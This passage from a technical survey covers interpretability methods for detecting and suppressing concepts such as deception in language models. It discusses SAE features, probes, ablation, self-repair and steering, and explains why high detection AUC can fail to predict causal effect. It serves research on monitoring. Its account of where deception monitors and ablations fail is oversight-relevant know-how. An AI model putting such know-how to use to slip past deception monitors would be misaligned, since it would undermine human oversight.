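Suppose features a and b both detect deception, and the output is

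4 × min(1, a + b)

On a deceptive reply both features are 1, and on an honest reply both are 0, so each has an AUC of 1.

| Reply | Edit | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | None | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Deceptive | Remove a | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Deceptive | Remove b | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Deceptive | Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | Add a | 1 | 0 | 4 |

An evaluator who ablated the features one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Attribution leads to the same conclusion and also predicts no effect from removing both features, because the output is flat wherever a + b is above 1. Integrated gradients does better on the pair. Along the path from (1, 1) to (0, 0), the slope with respect to each feature is zero for the first half and 4 for the second, so the method attributes a drop of 2 to each feature.

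Philosophers call this overdetermination. On David Lewis's counterfactual account, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without that cause. A deceptive answer with two sufficient causes therefore depends on neither. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that most causal methods in interpretability rely on this kind of dependence, so they systematically miss causes that have a duplicate.

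*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar case in which two nodes copy an input and the output is on if either node is on. A simplified model that keeps either node alone still gives the right output. The paper recommends reporting that either pathway suffices instead of picking one. Setting each node separately to the value it takes on a different input shows that both pathways work, as adding feature a to an honest reply does in the table.

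Real networks contain such duplicates. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studies a language model with units designed to be readable, one of which distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating that unit's output barely changed next-token predictions (by less than 0.001 nats). The paper attributes this to redundancy, because training had spread the distinction over many units, and recommends removing the shared direction from all of them at once.

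SAE features can also duplicate one another. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), 26.1% of the ten most dominant features in standard ReLU SAEs belonged to redundant pairs. The encoder directions in these pairs had an average similarity of 0.43, compared with 0.66 in redundant pairs of less dominant features. The paper suggests that an SAE may split one direction, such as colour, among several features that each respond to it in a different context. An evaluator looking for duplicates should compare decoder directions as well as activations, since two features can have nearly the same decoder direction but seldom activate together.

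Testing every combination is practical only for a small group, since even ten features have 45 pairs and 1,023 non-empty subsets. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every combination for groups of neurons in language models from three families, on the grounds that a single ablation can understate or overstate a component's role. With a longer shortlist, an evaluator can ablate all the features together and then restore them one at a time to see which bring the behaviour back.

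### Later layers that compensate for an ablation

In the example with a and b, the duplicate is active before the evaluator intervenes. Later layers may also compensate after a component is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated a single attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors redundant components.

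Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same thing for single attention heads, the units that make up an attention module. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, leaving out anything it does through later components. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared the change in the logit with the direct effect:

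self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is removed, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Heads in the later layers of many models showed some self-repair on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

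Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the activation by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the activation, so the divisor shrinks and what remains is scaled up. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the smaller divisor scales up the rest by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. They attribute another part to small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components add, and cancel less when a head is removed.

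Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of cancelling explains most apparent repair, and that nothing switches on after the ablation. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. They changed the signal in these neurons step by step, from its normal value to its value for the opposite answer, and measured what later neurons and other directions contributed at each step.

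A backup that switches on should contribute nothing new until the signal has fallen far enough, and then rise. The measured contributions instead followed a nearly straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the core signal is absent, and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is what the component contributes without the core signal. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight, because it opposes the core signal even in the intact model.

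Suppose a deception feature adds 2 to the output and a counterweight responds to the feature by subtracting 1, for a net contribution of 1. Ablating the feature removes both terms, so the output falls by 1 although the feature's direct effect was 2. The drop is smaller than 2 because the counterweight stops subtracting, but it might be mistaken for evidence that a backup supplied the missing 1.

The straight lines also predicted results at intermediate steps the researchers had left out of the fit, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This supports a gradual response over a sudden one, but it doesn't rule out other smooth curves. The directions came from a set chosen because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and the main experiments used a single task. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, much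 less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Both figures may be right, because one comes from single neurons on true-or-false questions and the other from attention heads on general text.

The difference matters if an operator plans to turn a feature down instead of removing it. With a counterweight, halving the feature gives about half the effect of removing it. If a backup switches on below some level, a small reduction could have as much effect as removing the feature completely. Scaling the feature down in several steps would show which case applies.

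None of these studies ablated SAE features. A feature's decoder direction is part of the same residual stream, so the same later components could respond to its removal, but the percentages may differ.

A TopK SAE can also create false signs of compensation. Li found that a small change is enough to push features just below the cutoff at the next layer over it. When a feature crossed the cutoff, its value typically changed 6 to 10 times as much as its encoder score, because the value jumped from zero to near the cutoff or fell back to zero. A feature that appears after an ablation may therefore reflect a small change in the activation rather than a backup.

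An ablation can change later features without changing the output. Mueller illustrates this with a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survives because of ducking, and ducks because of the boulder, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a feature might add 1 to the output and activate a later feature that subtracts 1. Ablating the first feature would change the later one, but the output would stay the same. An evaluator who wants to suppress a behaviour should therefore measure the behaviour itself.

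### A feature that the model doesn't use

A feature may also track the concept perfectly because it always occurs together with the thing the model uses. Guo and colleagues give a minimal example, an activation with two coordinates that are always equal:

H = (X, X), with output F(H) = the second coordinate

Suppose two coordinates both equal 1 on deceptive replies and 0 on honest ones, so each has an AUC of 1. A linear probe that predicts the output from the first coordinate fits perfectly with a slope of 1, which implies that adding 1 to that coordinate would raise the output by 1. The true effect is zero because the output depends only on the second coordinate.

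The two coordinates have the same value on every example, so no statistic computed from these activations can distinguish them. Their effects differ under intervention, since setting the first coordinate to zero leaves the output unchanged, while setting the second to zero removes it entirely.

Ablating the first coordinate alone gives the same result as ablating one of two redundant features. But adding 1 to the first coordinate in an honest reply leaves the output at 0, whereas adding either redundant feature raised it from 0 to 4. In a real model, the added amount should stay within the feature's usual range.

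### What observed activations leave undetermined

The example with two equal coordinates is artificial, but Guo and colleagues prove a more general result. Let F(H) be the model's output as a function of the activation H, and let Δ(H) be the edit that an intervention makes. The attribution is the average first-order effect:

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

where ∇F is the gradient of F and E is the average over prompts. The question is whether someone who has seen only activations and outputs on ordinary prompts, without looking inside F, could work out α.

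Ordinary prompts show how F behaves at the activations that occur. The differences between those activations span a space V. If ζ is any vector perpendicular to V, and x₁ is one of the observed activations, the function

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

agrees with F on every observed activation, since ζ · (x − x₁) is zero there. Every correlation, rank test and probe coefficient is therefore the same for both functions. But the attribution under F_ζ is α(Δ) + ū · ζ, where ū is the average edit. If ū lies even slightly outside V, a suitable ζ can give the attribution any value, positive or negative.

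Suppose two prompts have activations (0, 0) and (1, 0), with outputs 0 and 3. The function F(x, y) = 3x + ty fits both for every t, because y is zero on both prompts. Steering by one unit along (0.6, 0.8) changes the output by 1.8 + 0.8t, which is a rise of 1.8 if t is 0, no change if t is −2.25, and a fall of 2.2 if t is −5. The two prompts therefore don't determine whether steering raises the output, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

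The result concerns only what the data can establish. An evaluator with access to the weights can compute the gradient, which settles the attribution on those prompts. The proof also allows F to be any function in a broad class, so the observations might determine more if F were known in advance to have a restricted form.

Guo and colleagues compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, in groups of at most 11. More than 99.9% of a typical steering edit lay outside the space that such a group spans. This was almost inevitable with so few prompts and thousands of dimensions, and they note that the full population of prompts might span a much larger space. This argument might therefore not apply to a large enough sample, but the errors described next still would.

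### Why a probe mispredicts an intervention

The most direct way to turn an association into a prediction is to fit a straight line that predicts the output from a feature's score. Multiplying its slope by the average change that an intervention makes to the score gives the probe-implied change, ρ(Δ). Guo and colleagues show that the gap between this prediction and the attribution splits exactly into three terms:

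ρ(Δ) − α(Δ) = s + c − e

- **s, the Stein residual**, is the error from using a line fitted across prompts in place of the model's average local slope. It is zero if the output is a linear function of the activation.
- **c, the omitted-variable term**, arises because a feature's score usually rises and falls along with other parts of the activation. The probe credits the feature with their influence, but the intervention leaves them alone.
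- **e, the edit–gradient covariance**, arises when the size of the edit and the slope of the output vary together across prompts. It is zero for steering, which adds the same amount every time.

The paper gives a small example of each. The last column below adds the average change in the output from making the whole edit.

| Activation | Output | Edit | Probe-implied change | Attribution | Source of the gap | Actual change |
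|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | s = −2 | 4 |
| (X, X) | Second coordinate | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | c = 1 | 0 |
| x = 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set to zero | −0.5 | −1 | e = −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the probe happens to be right and the attribution is too large by a factor of two, because the output curves and its gradient at x = 2 is steeper than its average slope between x = 2 and zero. The theorem shows how the probe differs from the first-order effect, but experiments have to establish how close that effect is to the real one. The theorem therefore doesn't show that attribution always predicts an ablation better than a probe does.

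The deception example can show the effect of the covariance term if the slope varies by reply. The values are still 8, 6, 5 and 3, and the average slope is still 0.2. If the slope is 0.4 on the two replies with the highest values and zero on the others, the average drop is 1.4. If it is 0.4 on the other two instead, the drop is 0.8. The AUC is 1 in both cases. In the ablations that Guo and colleagues analysed, the covariance term was larger than the product of the average value and average slope for 17% to 52% of feature–task pairs, depending on the model. It reversed the predicted sign for 4% to 26% of pairs.

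### How large the gap was in four models

Guo and colleagues tested four model–SAE pairs, at one layer each, on eleven tasks ranging from factual recall to simple arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others to test them. They measured the log-probability the model assigned to the correct answer, rescaled within each task.

The researchers selected features whose activations were important for predicting this output. For each feature, they fitted a probe to the activation's component along the decoder direction at the last prompt token, then compared the probe's coefficient with the attribution for steering by one unit. In a separate test, they ablated each feature and checked whether the gradient and the probe had predicted the direction of the change.

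| Model | Feature–task pairs | Attribution as a share of the coefficient (median) | Correct sign for ablation, gradient | Correct sign for ablation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

When a probe implied that steering would raise the output by 1, the first-order effect was typically between 0.03 and 0.05. Actual steering by small amounts confirmed that the error came from the probes. Among features chosen for having the largest coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect.

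Noise in the coefficients could produce small ratios even without a real gap. In simulations of that case, the median ratios were about 7% to 23%, and none of 20,000 simulations for any model gave a median as low as the observed one. The evidence for individual features is weaker, since tests found a statistically significant gap for only 227 of the 756 pairs.

The sign agreement of 17% to 35% cannot be compared directly with a coin toss, because predictions of zero counted as wrong. A probe that reads only the last token predicts zero for any feature that is inactive there. In 213 of the 548 pairs with a non-negligible ablation attribution, the feature never fired at the last token. In the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for example, a feature might fire only on "Turkey" and still influence the answer through attention, an effect the probe would miss. A fairer comparison uses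 only the 141 pairs whose steering attribution and coefficient were both significantly different from zero. The signs disagreed in 27 of them, or 19%.

When the researchers averaged each feature over all the tokens in the prompt, the share of pairs for which the probe missed the edit entirely fell to 2% or less. But the averaged probes still overstated the attribution, typically by a factor of 3 to 18, probably because feature directions overlap. The researchers estimated that the variance inflation of a typical direction's score, which would be 1 if there were no overlap with other active features, was between 78 and 142.

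### Choosing features by rank

One comparison comes close to choosing features by AUC. For each task, Guo and colleagues split prompts into two groups, those where the model gave the correct answer a high log-probability and those where it gave a low one, and left out the middle third. They then ranked features by the Mann–Whitney statistic, which counts how often a value from one group exceeds a value from the other. Dividing that count by the number of pairs gives the AUC. They ablated up to ten of the top features together on new prompts and did the same with features chosen by attribution.

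| Model | Average effect, chosen by attribution | Average effect, chosen by rank test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.467 | 0.052 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.511 | 0.235 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.165 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.310 | 0.032 |

The effects are absolute values, measured in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability. The features chosen by attribution had the larger effect in all 28 combinations of model and task. This comparison somewhat favours attribution, because that method picked the set with the largest predicted effect on the same outcome. A large effect may also be unhelpful, since removing the features could make an answer more likely when an operator wants to suppress it.

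Attribution's advantage over the selection statistic shrinks as interventions grow. Among features that had already passed selection, attribution ranked the one with the strongest steering response first in all 28 combinations when the steering step was one standard deviation of the feature's score, in 16 when the step equaled the feature's highest activation, and in 5 when it was five times that activation. The selection statistic ranked that feature first in 2 to 4 combinations at every step size, about as often as random choice would.

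Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, found a similar division when they built directions for known concepts from scratch. They used ten language models and 15 tasks, such as distinguishing "she" from "he" in the same sentence. Directions built from differences in activations were the best detectors, while those built from differences in gradients were the best for changing the model's output.

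Part of that division may arise because the two methods read the model at different positions. To get different activations for "she" and "he", the researchers had to put the word into the text first, which makes detection easier. But an intervention has to act before the model writes the word. When they selected SAE features from the position before the word, detection got worse and intervention improved in most models, although the features remained far behind the gradient methods at intervention.

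### What this means for AUC on a concept label

The target in Guo and colleagues' experiments is the model's own output, whereas a monitor's AUC usually measures agreement with a concept label, such as a person's judgement that a reply is deceptive. The ratios of 2.8% to 4.6% therefore don't measure how badly AUC predicts the effect of an ablation, and the three-term formula doesn't apply to AUC directly. AUC also isn't measured in units of output, so it doesn't imply a size for the effect.

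A concept label provides less information about an intervention's effect than the model's output does. Computing a feature's AUC requires only the feature's values and the labels, not the layers after the SAE. If someone replaced those layers with ones that ignored the feature, the AUC on the same labeled texts would be identical, but ablating the feature would have no effect. Guo and colleagues' result is stronger because it shows that even an association with the output that the intervention is supposed to change can fail to determine the intervention's effect.

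Attribution also has limits. It would give zero for both redundant features in the earlier example, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether a feature is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. When they ablated whole sets of features, the summed gradient predictions did not fully match the measured effect. In Gemma-2-9B, interactions between the features accounted for more than half of the error. An average can also hide an effect that changes with context, as with the pointer-like features in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*.

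### Finding the cause of a weak effect

The causes can occur together, so a positive test for one cause doesn't rule out the others. All the tests below need the same matched controls as any ablation.

| Possible cause of a weak effect | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The feature's values are small | Compare the values with the activation's length, then steer by a larger amount within the usual range of activations | The effect grows roughly in proportion to the edit |
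| The output responds weakly to the direction | Compute the slope d · g and steer by amounts that work for other features | The slope is near zero and steering has little effect |
| Another feature carries the same information | Ablate the features separately and together, then add each one to negatives | The joint ablation does more than the sum of the separate ones, and adding either feature produces the behaviour |
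| Later layers compensate | Repeat the ablation with later components held at their original outputs | The effect is larger when those components can't change |
| The feature accompanies the cause but the model doesn't use it | Add the feature to negatives, then ablate other features that correlate with it | Adding it does nothing, and ablating one of the others removes the behaviour |
| The model uses the feature at other tokens | Ablate it at the last token only, then at every token | Only the wider ablation has an effect |
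| Effects cancel across prompts | Plot the effect for each prompt instead of averaging | Large effects appear with opposite signs |

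## Experiments that measured detection and effect together

In the neutrino study, one feature passed every detection test but had almost no effect when the researchers removed it. Other researchers have measured detection and effect together in language models, image models and a driving system, but they define detection differently. Some report AUC on labelled texts, while others report how closely two directions match or how accurate a feature's text label is. Most also tested amplification, so their results are less direct evidence about suppression.

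### Taking a truth probe apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started from a probe already known to work. They gave the chat version of Gemma-2-9B simple factual statements, for example about cities, inventors or chemical symbols, and told it to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False". At layer 20, a single direction w separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. Removing w from the activation changed the model's answer on 18% of statements, so its answers depended on w to some extent.

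To find which of an SAE's 16,384 features were responsible, the researchers ranked them in two ways. One ranking used |w · dᵢ|, which measures how closely a feature's decoder direction lines up with the probe. The other used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to the feature's value. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Chance would give fewer than one, but 88 of the features most aligned with the probe were missing from the gradient list.

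Next they ablated three equal-sized sets of features: those on both lists, those on the probe's list only, and random ones. The table gives the share of answers that changed.

| Test | Shared features | Probe-only features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, 16 to 54 shared features | 13% to 27% | 6% | 1% |
| Average of five resamples, 23 shared features | 10.5% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
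| Held-out half of the data, 28 shared features | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1.0% |

The model went on answering "True" or "False" throughout, so incoherent text can't explain the changes.

The researchers ranked the features and measured the ablations on the same statements in the main analysis, so the held-out row is the best evidence. In that row, the gap between shared and probe-only features is 3.7 points, or about 30 of 800 statements. The shared features had an advantage because the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the outcome being measured. The probe-only features also had some effect, changing more than eight times as many answers as random features did.

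The 27% figure also depends on the number of shared features in the set. The percentage of changed answers rose to 31% with 96 features, then fell to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answers in the opposite direction.

### Alignment with a probe is not contribution to it

A more basic weakness of the ranking by |w · dᵢ| is that it ignores whether a feature fires and how strongly. A feature with value fᵢ adds fᵢ(w · dᵢ) to the probe's score. A feature with an alignment of 0.5 and a typical value of 0.1 therefore adds 0.05, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and a value of 10 adds 2. The ranking places the first feature higher, although the second contributes 40 times as much.

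Tiwari and colleagues therefore built another set by training a mask to keep the features that contributed most to the probe's actual scores. They compared it with the others at 16 features each:

| Features ablated | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by the two rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
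| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features that contributed most to detection also had the largest effect on the answers, nearly as large as the effect of removing the whole probe direction. So this experiment is weaker evidence for a split between detection and effect than the paper's title suggests. It mainly shows that the angle between a feature's decoder direction and a good probe is a poor predictor of both the feature's contribution to detection and its effect on the answers. Tiwari and colleagues accept most of this and limit their conclusion to rankings that leave out activation values.

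The high-gradient features probably score low for a similar reason. The ranking used to select them leaves out the size of the edit, which is zero for a feature that never fires. The attribution that Guo and colleagues tested includes it. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the shared set works because its features are both active and aligned, but neither ranking includes activity, so this explanation needs a separate test.

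The size of the edit does not explain the differences. Ablating the 16 features closest to the probe removed 13.9% of the activation's length, and ablating the 16 shared features removed only 5.7%. All the results come from one model, one layer, one SAE and one task, and the researchers did not measure the AUC of individual features.

### Real effects that nobody would want

An ablation can change behaviour far more than its controls do without making the model's answers more accurate. In a run on 800 statements, the model was following an instruction to answer wrongly, so only 40% of its answers were correct. Ablating the 16 shared features lowered this to 33%. The ablation turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", because it had made the model more inclined to answer "False", whatever the facts were. An operator who counted only changed answers might have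 concluded that these features controlled deception.

*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, ICML 2026) found the same problem in a more damaging form. It studied hallucination, in which a model invents facts, and reported on SAE features that respond to whether a language model has information about the person or thing named in a question. An operator might hope to use such a feature to make the model decline questions about unknown names and answer questions about known ones, which Vicentino calls refusal calibration.

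In Qwen3.6-27B, the best single feature separated known from unknown names with an AUC of 0.814 (95% interval 0.731 to 0.898). A logistic regression probe one layer later had an AUC of 0.887, but the intervals overlapped. Steering with the feature had no effect on refusal calibration.

Vicentino then ablated 200 features at once, 0.3% of the dictionary. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than that of ablating random sets of 200, which would normally count as strong evidence. But after the ablation, the model made things up more often. When another language model judged its answers to questions about known names, the share of wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero.

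The share of replies that were neither right nor wrong, calculated by subtraction, fell from 30% to 23%. If most of these were refusals, counting refusals alone would have suggested an improvement, because the model was declining fewer questions about names it supposedly knew. The random control shows that the chosen features matter more than others, but not whether removing them helps, so it could not reveal this mistake.

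The baseline accuracy of 8% also leaves some doubt about the labels. "Known" may mean here that the model recognises a name without knowing enough to answer questions about it. That would be one reason a feature could detect known names well but be of little use for deciding when to answer.

### Picking the better detector did not give better steering

These two studies each concern one concept. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of detection and steering. It uses 500 concepts from the published descriptions of SAE features for Gemma 2. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contained it, and the negative examples included texts that used a related word in a different sense.

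The researchers measured detection by AUC. To measure steering, they had the steered model answer ordinary instructions, and a second language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero for any grade gives zero. They tried 14 steering strengths per concept, picked the one that scored best on five instructions and reported its score on five others.

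The table shows averages over two layers each of the 2B and 9B models.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE feature with the highest AUC on training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Directly learned steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
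| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The two SAE rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same dictionaries and differ only in how the researchers chose the feature. Choosing by AUC instead of by description raised the average AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than either SAE method. The AUCs of the three best detectors differ by only 0.004, while their steering scores vary more than fivefold.

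A simple prompt asking for the concept scored 0.894 on steering, well above every method in the table. Wu and colleagues also trained a classifier that only counted words, and its detection AUC of 0.914 nearly matched that of the best SAE features. It is therefore unclear how many of those features detected the concept rather than its typical words.

The 2B results have another flaw. No SAEs existed for the chat version of that model, so the researchers used SAEs trained on the version before chat training. This mismatch could weaken both detection and steering, but it probably isn't the main reason for the poor scores, because the 9B results didn't involve it and were no better. Features chosen by description had AUCs of 0.631 and 0.659 at the two 9B layers, compared with 0.735 and 0.755 at the two 2B layers, and steering scores were similar for the two models.

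### Scoring features by what they promote

Arad and colleagues used their "primary" and "hair" features to show that a feature can fire on one thing and promote another. They attribute AxBench's low steering scores partly to the choice of features, and they defined two scores to tell the kinds of feature apart. To compute either score, they first multiply a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into logits. This technique, called the logit lens, lists the 20 tokens that the direction most promotes.

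The **input score** is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on that list. The **output score** takes one run of the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the feature strongly amplified. For the listed token that the amplified model ranks highest, with rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, it computes

(1 − r/V) × p

and subtracts the same quantity for the unamplified model. The "primary" feature had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The "hair" feature had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81.

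Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and 9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero, and those in the last third showed the reverse. Features in the layers between had low scores on both. Few features scored high on both.

They then reran AxBench's steering test on the 9B model, leaving out features with low output scores:

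| Features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain, but this compares the filtered rerun with the published scores. Their unfiltered rerun already did much better than the published run, so something else in the set-up had changed. Within the rerun, the filter improved steering by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Each concept has its own feature, so dropping a feature also drops a concept, whereas the other methods had to steer towards all 500 concepts.

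The filter is still useful for finding features to steer with, since it takes one run of the model per feature and needs no labelled data. It gives no information about how well a feature detects anything.

### Ninety autoencoders compared

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared whole SAEs instead of individual features. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability by the accuracy of its features' automatic text labels, and scored its steering following AxBench.

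The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between label quality and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.159 to 0.419. In a random pair of these SAEs, the one with the better labels also steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54. It was slightly negative, though not reliably so, among gated SAEs and among SAEs with around 520 or 820 active features per token.

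Wang and colleagues suspected that features with no steering effect were obscuring the relationship between interpretability and steering performance, so they repeated the analysis with features that strongly changed how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. On average, these features steered 53% better than features picked by Arad and colleagues' output score, but the correlation between interpretability and steering performance fell to about zero.

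A feature with an accurate label can still miss most examples of its concept, so we can't treat 0.298 as the correlation between AUC and steering. The study also averages over each SAE's features, so it can't show whether the better-labelled features within one SAE steer better.

### The gap changes with depth

In a network with many layers, information can be present in one place before the model uses it there, or remain after the model has stopped using it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, traced this in a vision transformer, a model that cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. They trained it until it could count up to ten black shapes on a white grid without error. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the patches, and the model reads its answer from that token after the last of its 12 layers.

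The researchers measured detection by training linear probes to read the total count from a single token. They measured effect with activation patching, copying a token's activation from the run on one image into the run on another and checking whether the answer moved towards the first image's count.

| Token | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
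| Patch containing a shape | Middle | Only weakly | Yes |
| Patch containing a shape | Final | Yes, above 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

Here the mismatch between detection and effect runs in both directions. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that it reflects how information moves through the model. In their account, attention in the middle layers is still moving information from the patches to CLS, so changing a patch affects the answer. Changing CLS at that stage has little effect because later layers keep updating it. By the final layers, CLS already contains the information needed for the answer, and the patches hold a copy of the count that the model no longer uses.

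The weakly readable patches did not transfer the full count, either. In one test, the researchers took a shape's token from an image with three shapes and copied it into the run on an image with only that shape. At layers 7 and 8, the model's answer rose from one to two, but never to three. Patching replaces everything in the token, including information that a probe for the count would not detect, so the effect may come from partial information that later layers combine. The evidence comes from 20 pairs of images and one small model, and the researchers worked with whole tokens, not SAE features.

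The best layer for an SAE depends on its purpose, because the layer with the highest AUC may come after the model has used the information. A monitor can work well at that layer, but an ablation there could come too late to affect the output.

### The gap during training

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) looked for a similar gap during training. Xun used six Pythia language models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each saved at eight points between steps 1,000 and 143,000. On four families of tasks, Xun trained a linear probe to read the target variable from the activations, then steered along the probe's direction and measured the change in the model's preference for the right answer. Random directions of the same length served as controls.

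By step 1,000, the probes' AUC was at least 0.990 for every model size. The models' own answers took much longer to become informative. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUC of the answer scores rose from 0.524, close to guessing, to 0.909 at the last checkpoint. Steering along the probe direction rarely worked. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, its effect was within two standard deviations of the effect of random directions. Chance alone would put about two combinations outside that range. In the five that fell outside it, steering made the answers worse four times and improved them once, in the largest model at step 8,000.

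When a probe is nearly perfect on a model that has barely begun to train, the model may not have computed the variable. The variable may be easy to read from the wording of the prompt, which the probe can recover from the network's activations. The random-label control that Hewitt and Liang used, or a probe on an untrained copy of the model, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

Xun attributes the failure of steering to the model writing the variable more and more strongly while making almost no use of it. The activation's component along the probe direction grew by up to 57 times, while the effect of a unit step stayed below 0.11% of that component. This percentage is hard to interpret because it divides a change in logits by a length in activation space. A fixed step is also a smaller relative change to a larger activation, but Xun reports that the results stayed flat over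 a range of step sizes, so relative step size probably doesn't fully explain the failure.

The study tested whether the onset of control shifts regularly with model size or with training time, using hypotheses and decision rules fixed in advance. Both tests were indeterminate. A replication on the OLMo-2 models pointed the same way as the main results but counted only as "weak" under the rules. The pattern of early reading without steering is therefore a post hoc description of the data, and it applies to probe directions at one site per task, not to SAE features.

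### A feature that can be steered but not read

The opposite case, an effect without detection, has a simple geometric cause in some SAEs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) found it in a toy model whose true features were known. The model had 8 dimensions for 32 features, and it kept the 22 most important and dropped the rest. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on the model's activations, a good one that kept 4 features active and a poor one that kept 13. A true feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

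| | Good SAE (k = 4) | Poor SAE (k = 13) |
|---|---|---|
| True features recovered, of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered, but the matching SAE feature never fires | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Cosine similarity of those matches | above 0.999 | 0.986 to 0.9995 |

These figures come from a rerun that Bal designed to give identical results each time on the same system. On a Windows machine, the poor SAE had 19 recovered features and 4 that never fired, because one feature was almost exactly at the cutoff. The paper's abstract still gives 77% for the poor SAE, a figure from earlier runs. That figure is unsuitable because it counted the best match for all 22 features, and most of those matches were below the 0.90 threshold.

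The silent matches came from pairs of true features that pointed in opposite directions. Suppose a model represents honesty as d = (1, 0) and deception as −d = (−1, 0). An SAE can cover both with one decoder direction d. The encoder computes 1 on an honest reply, so the feature fires, but it computes −1 on a deceptive reply, which ReLU sets to zero. The decoder direction matches deception exactly apart from the sign, yet the feature never fires on deceptive replies, so ablating it there does nothing. Subtracting d from the activation would still push the model towards deception.

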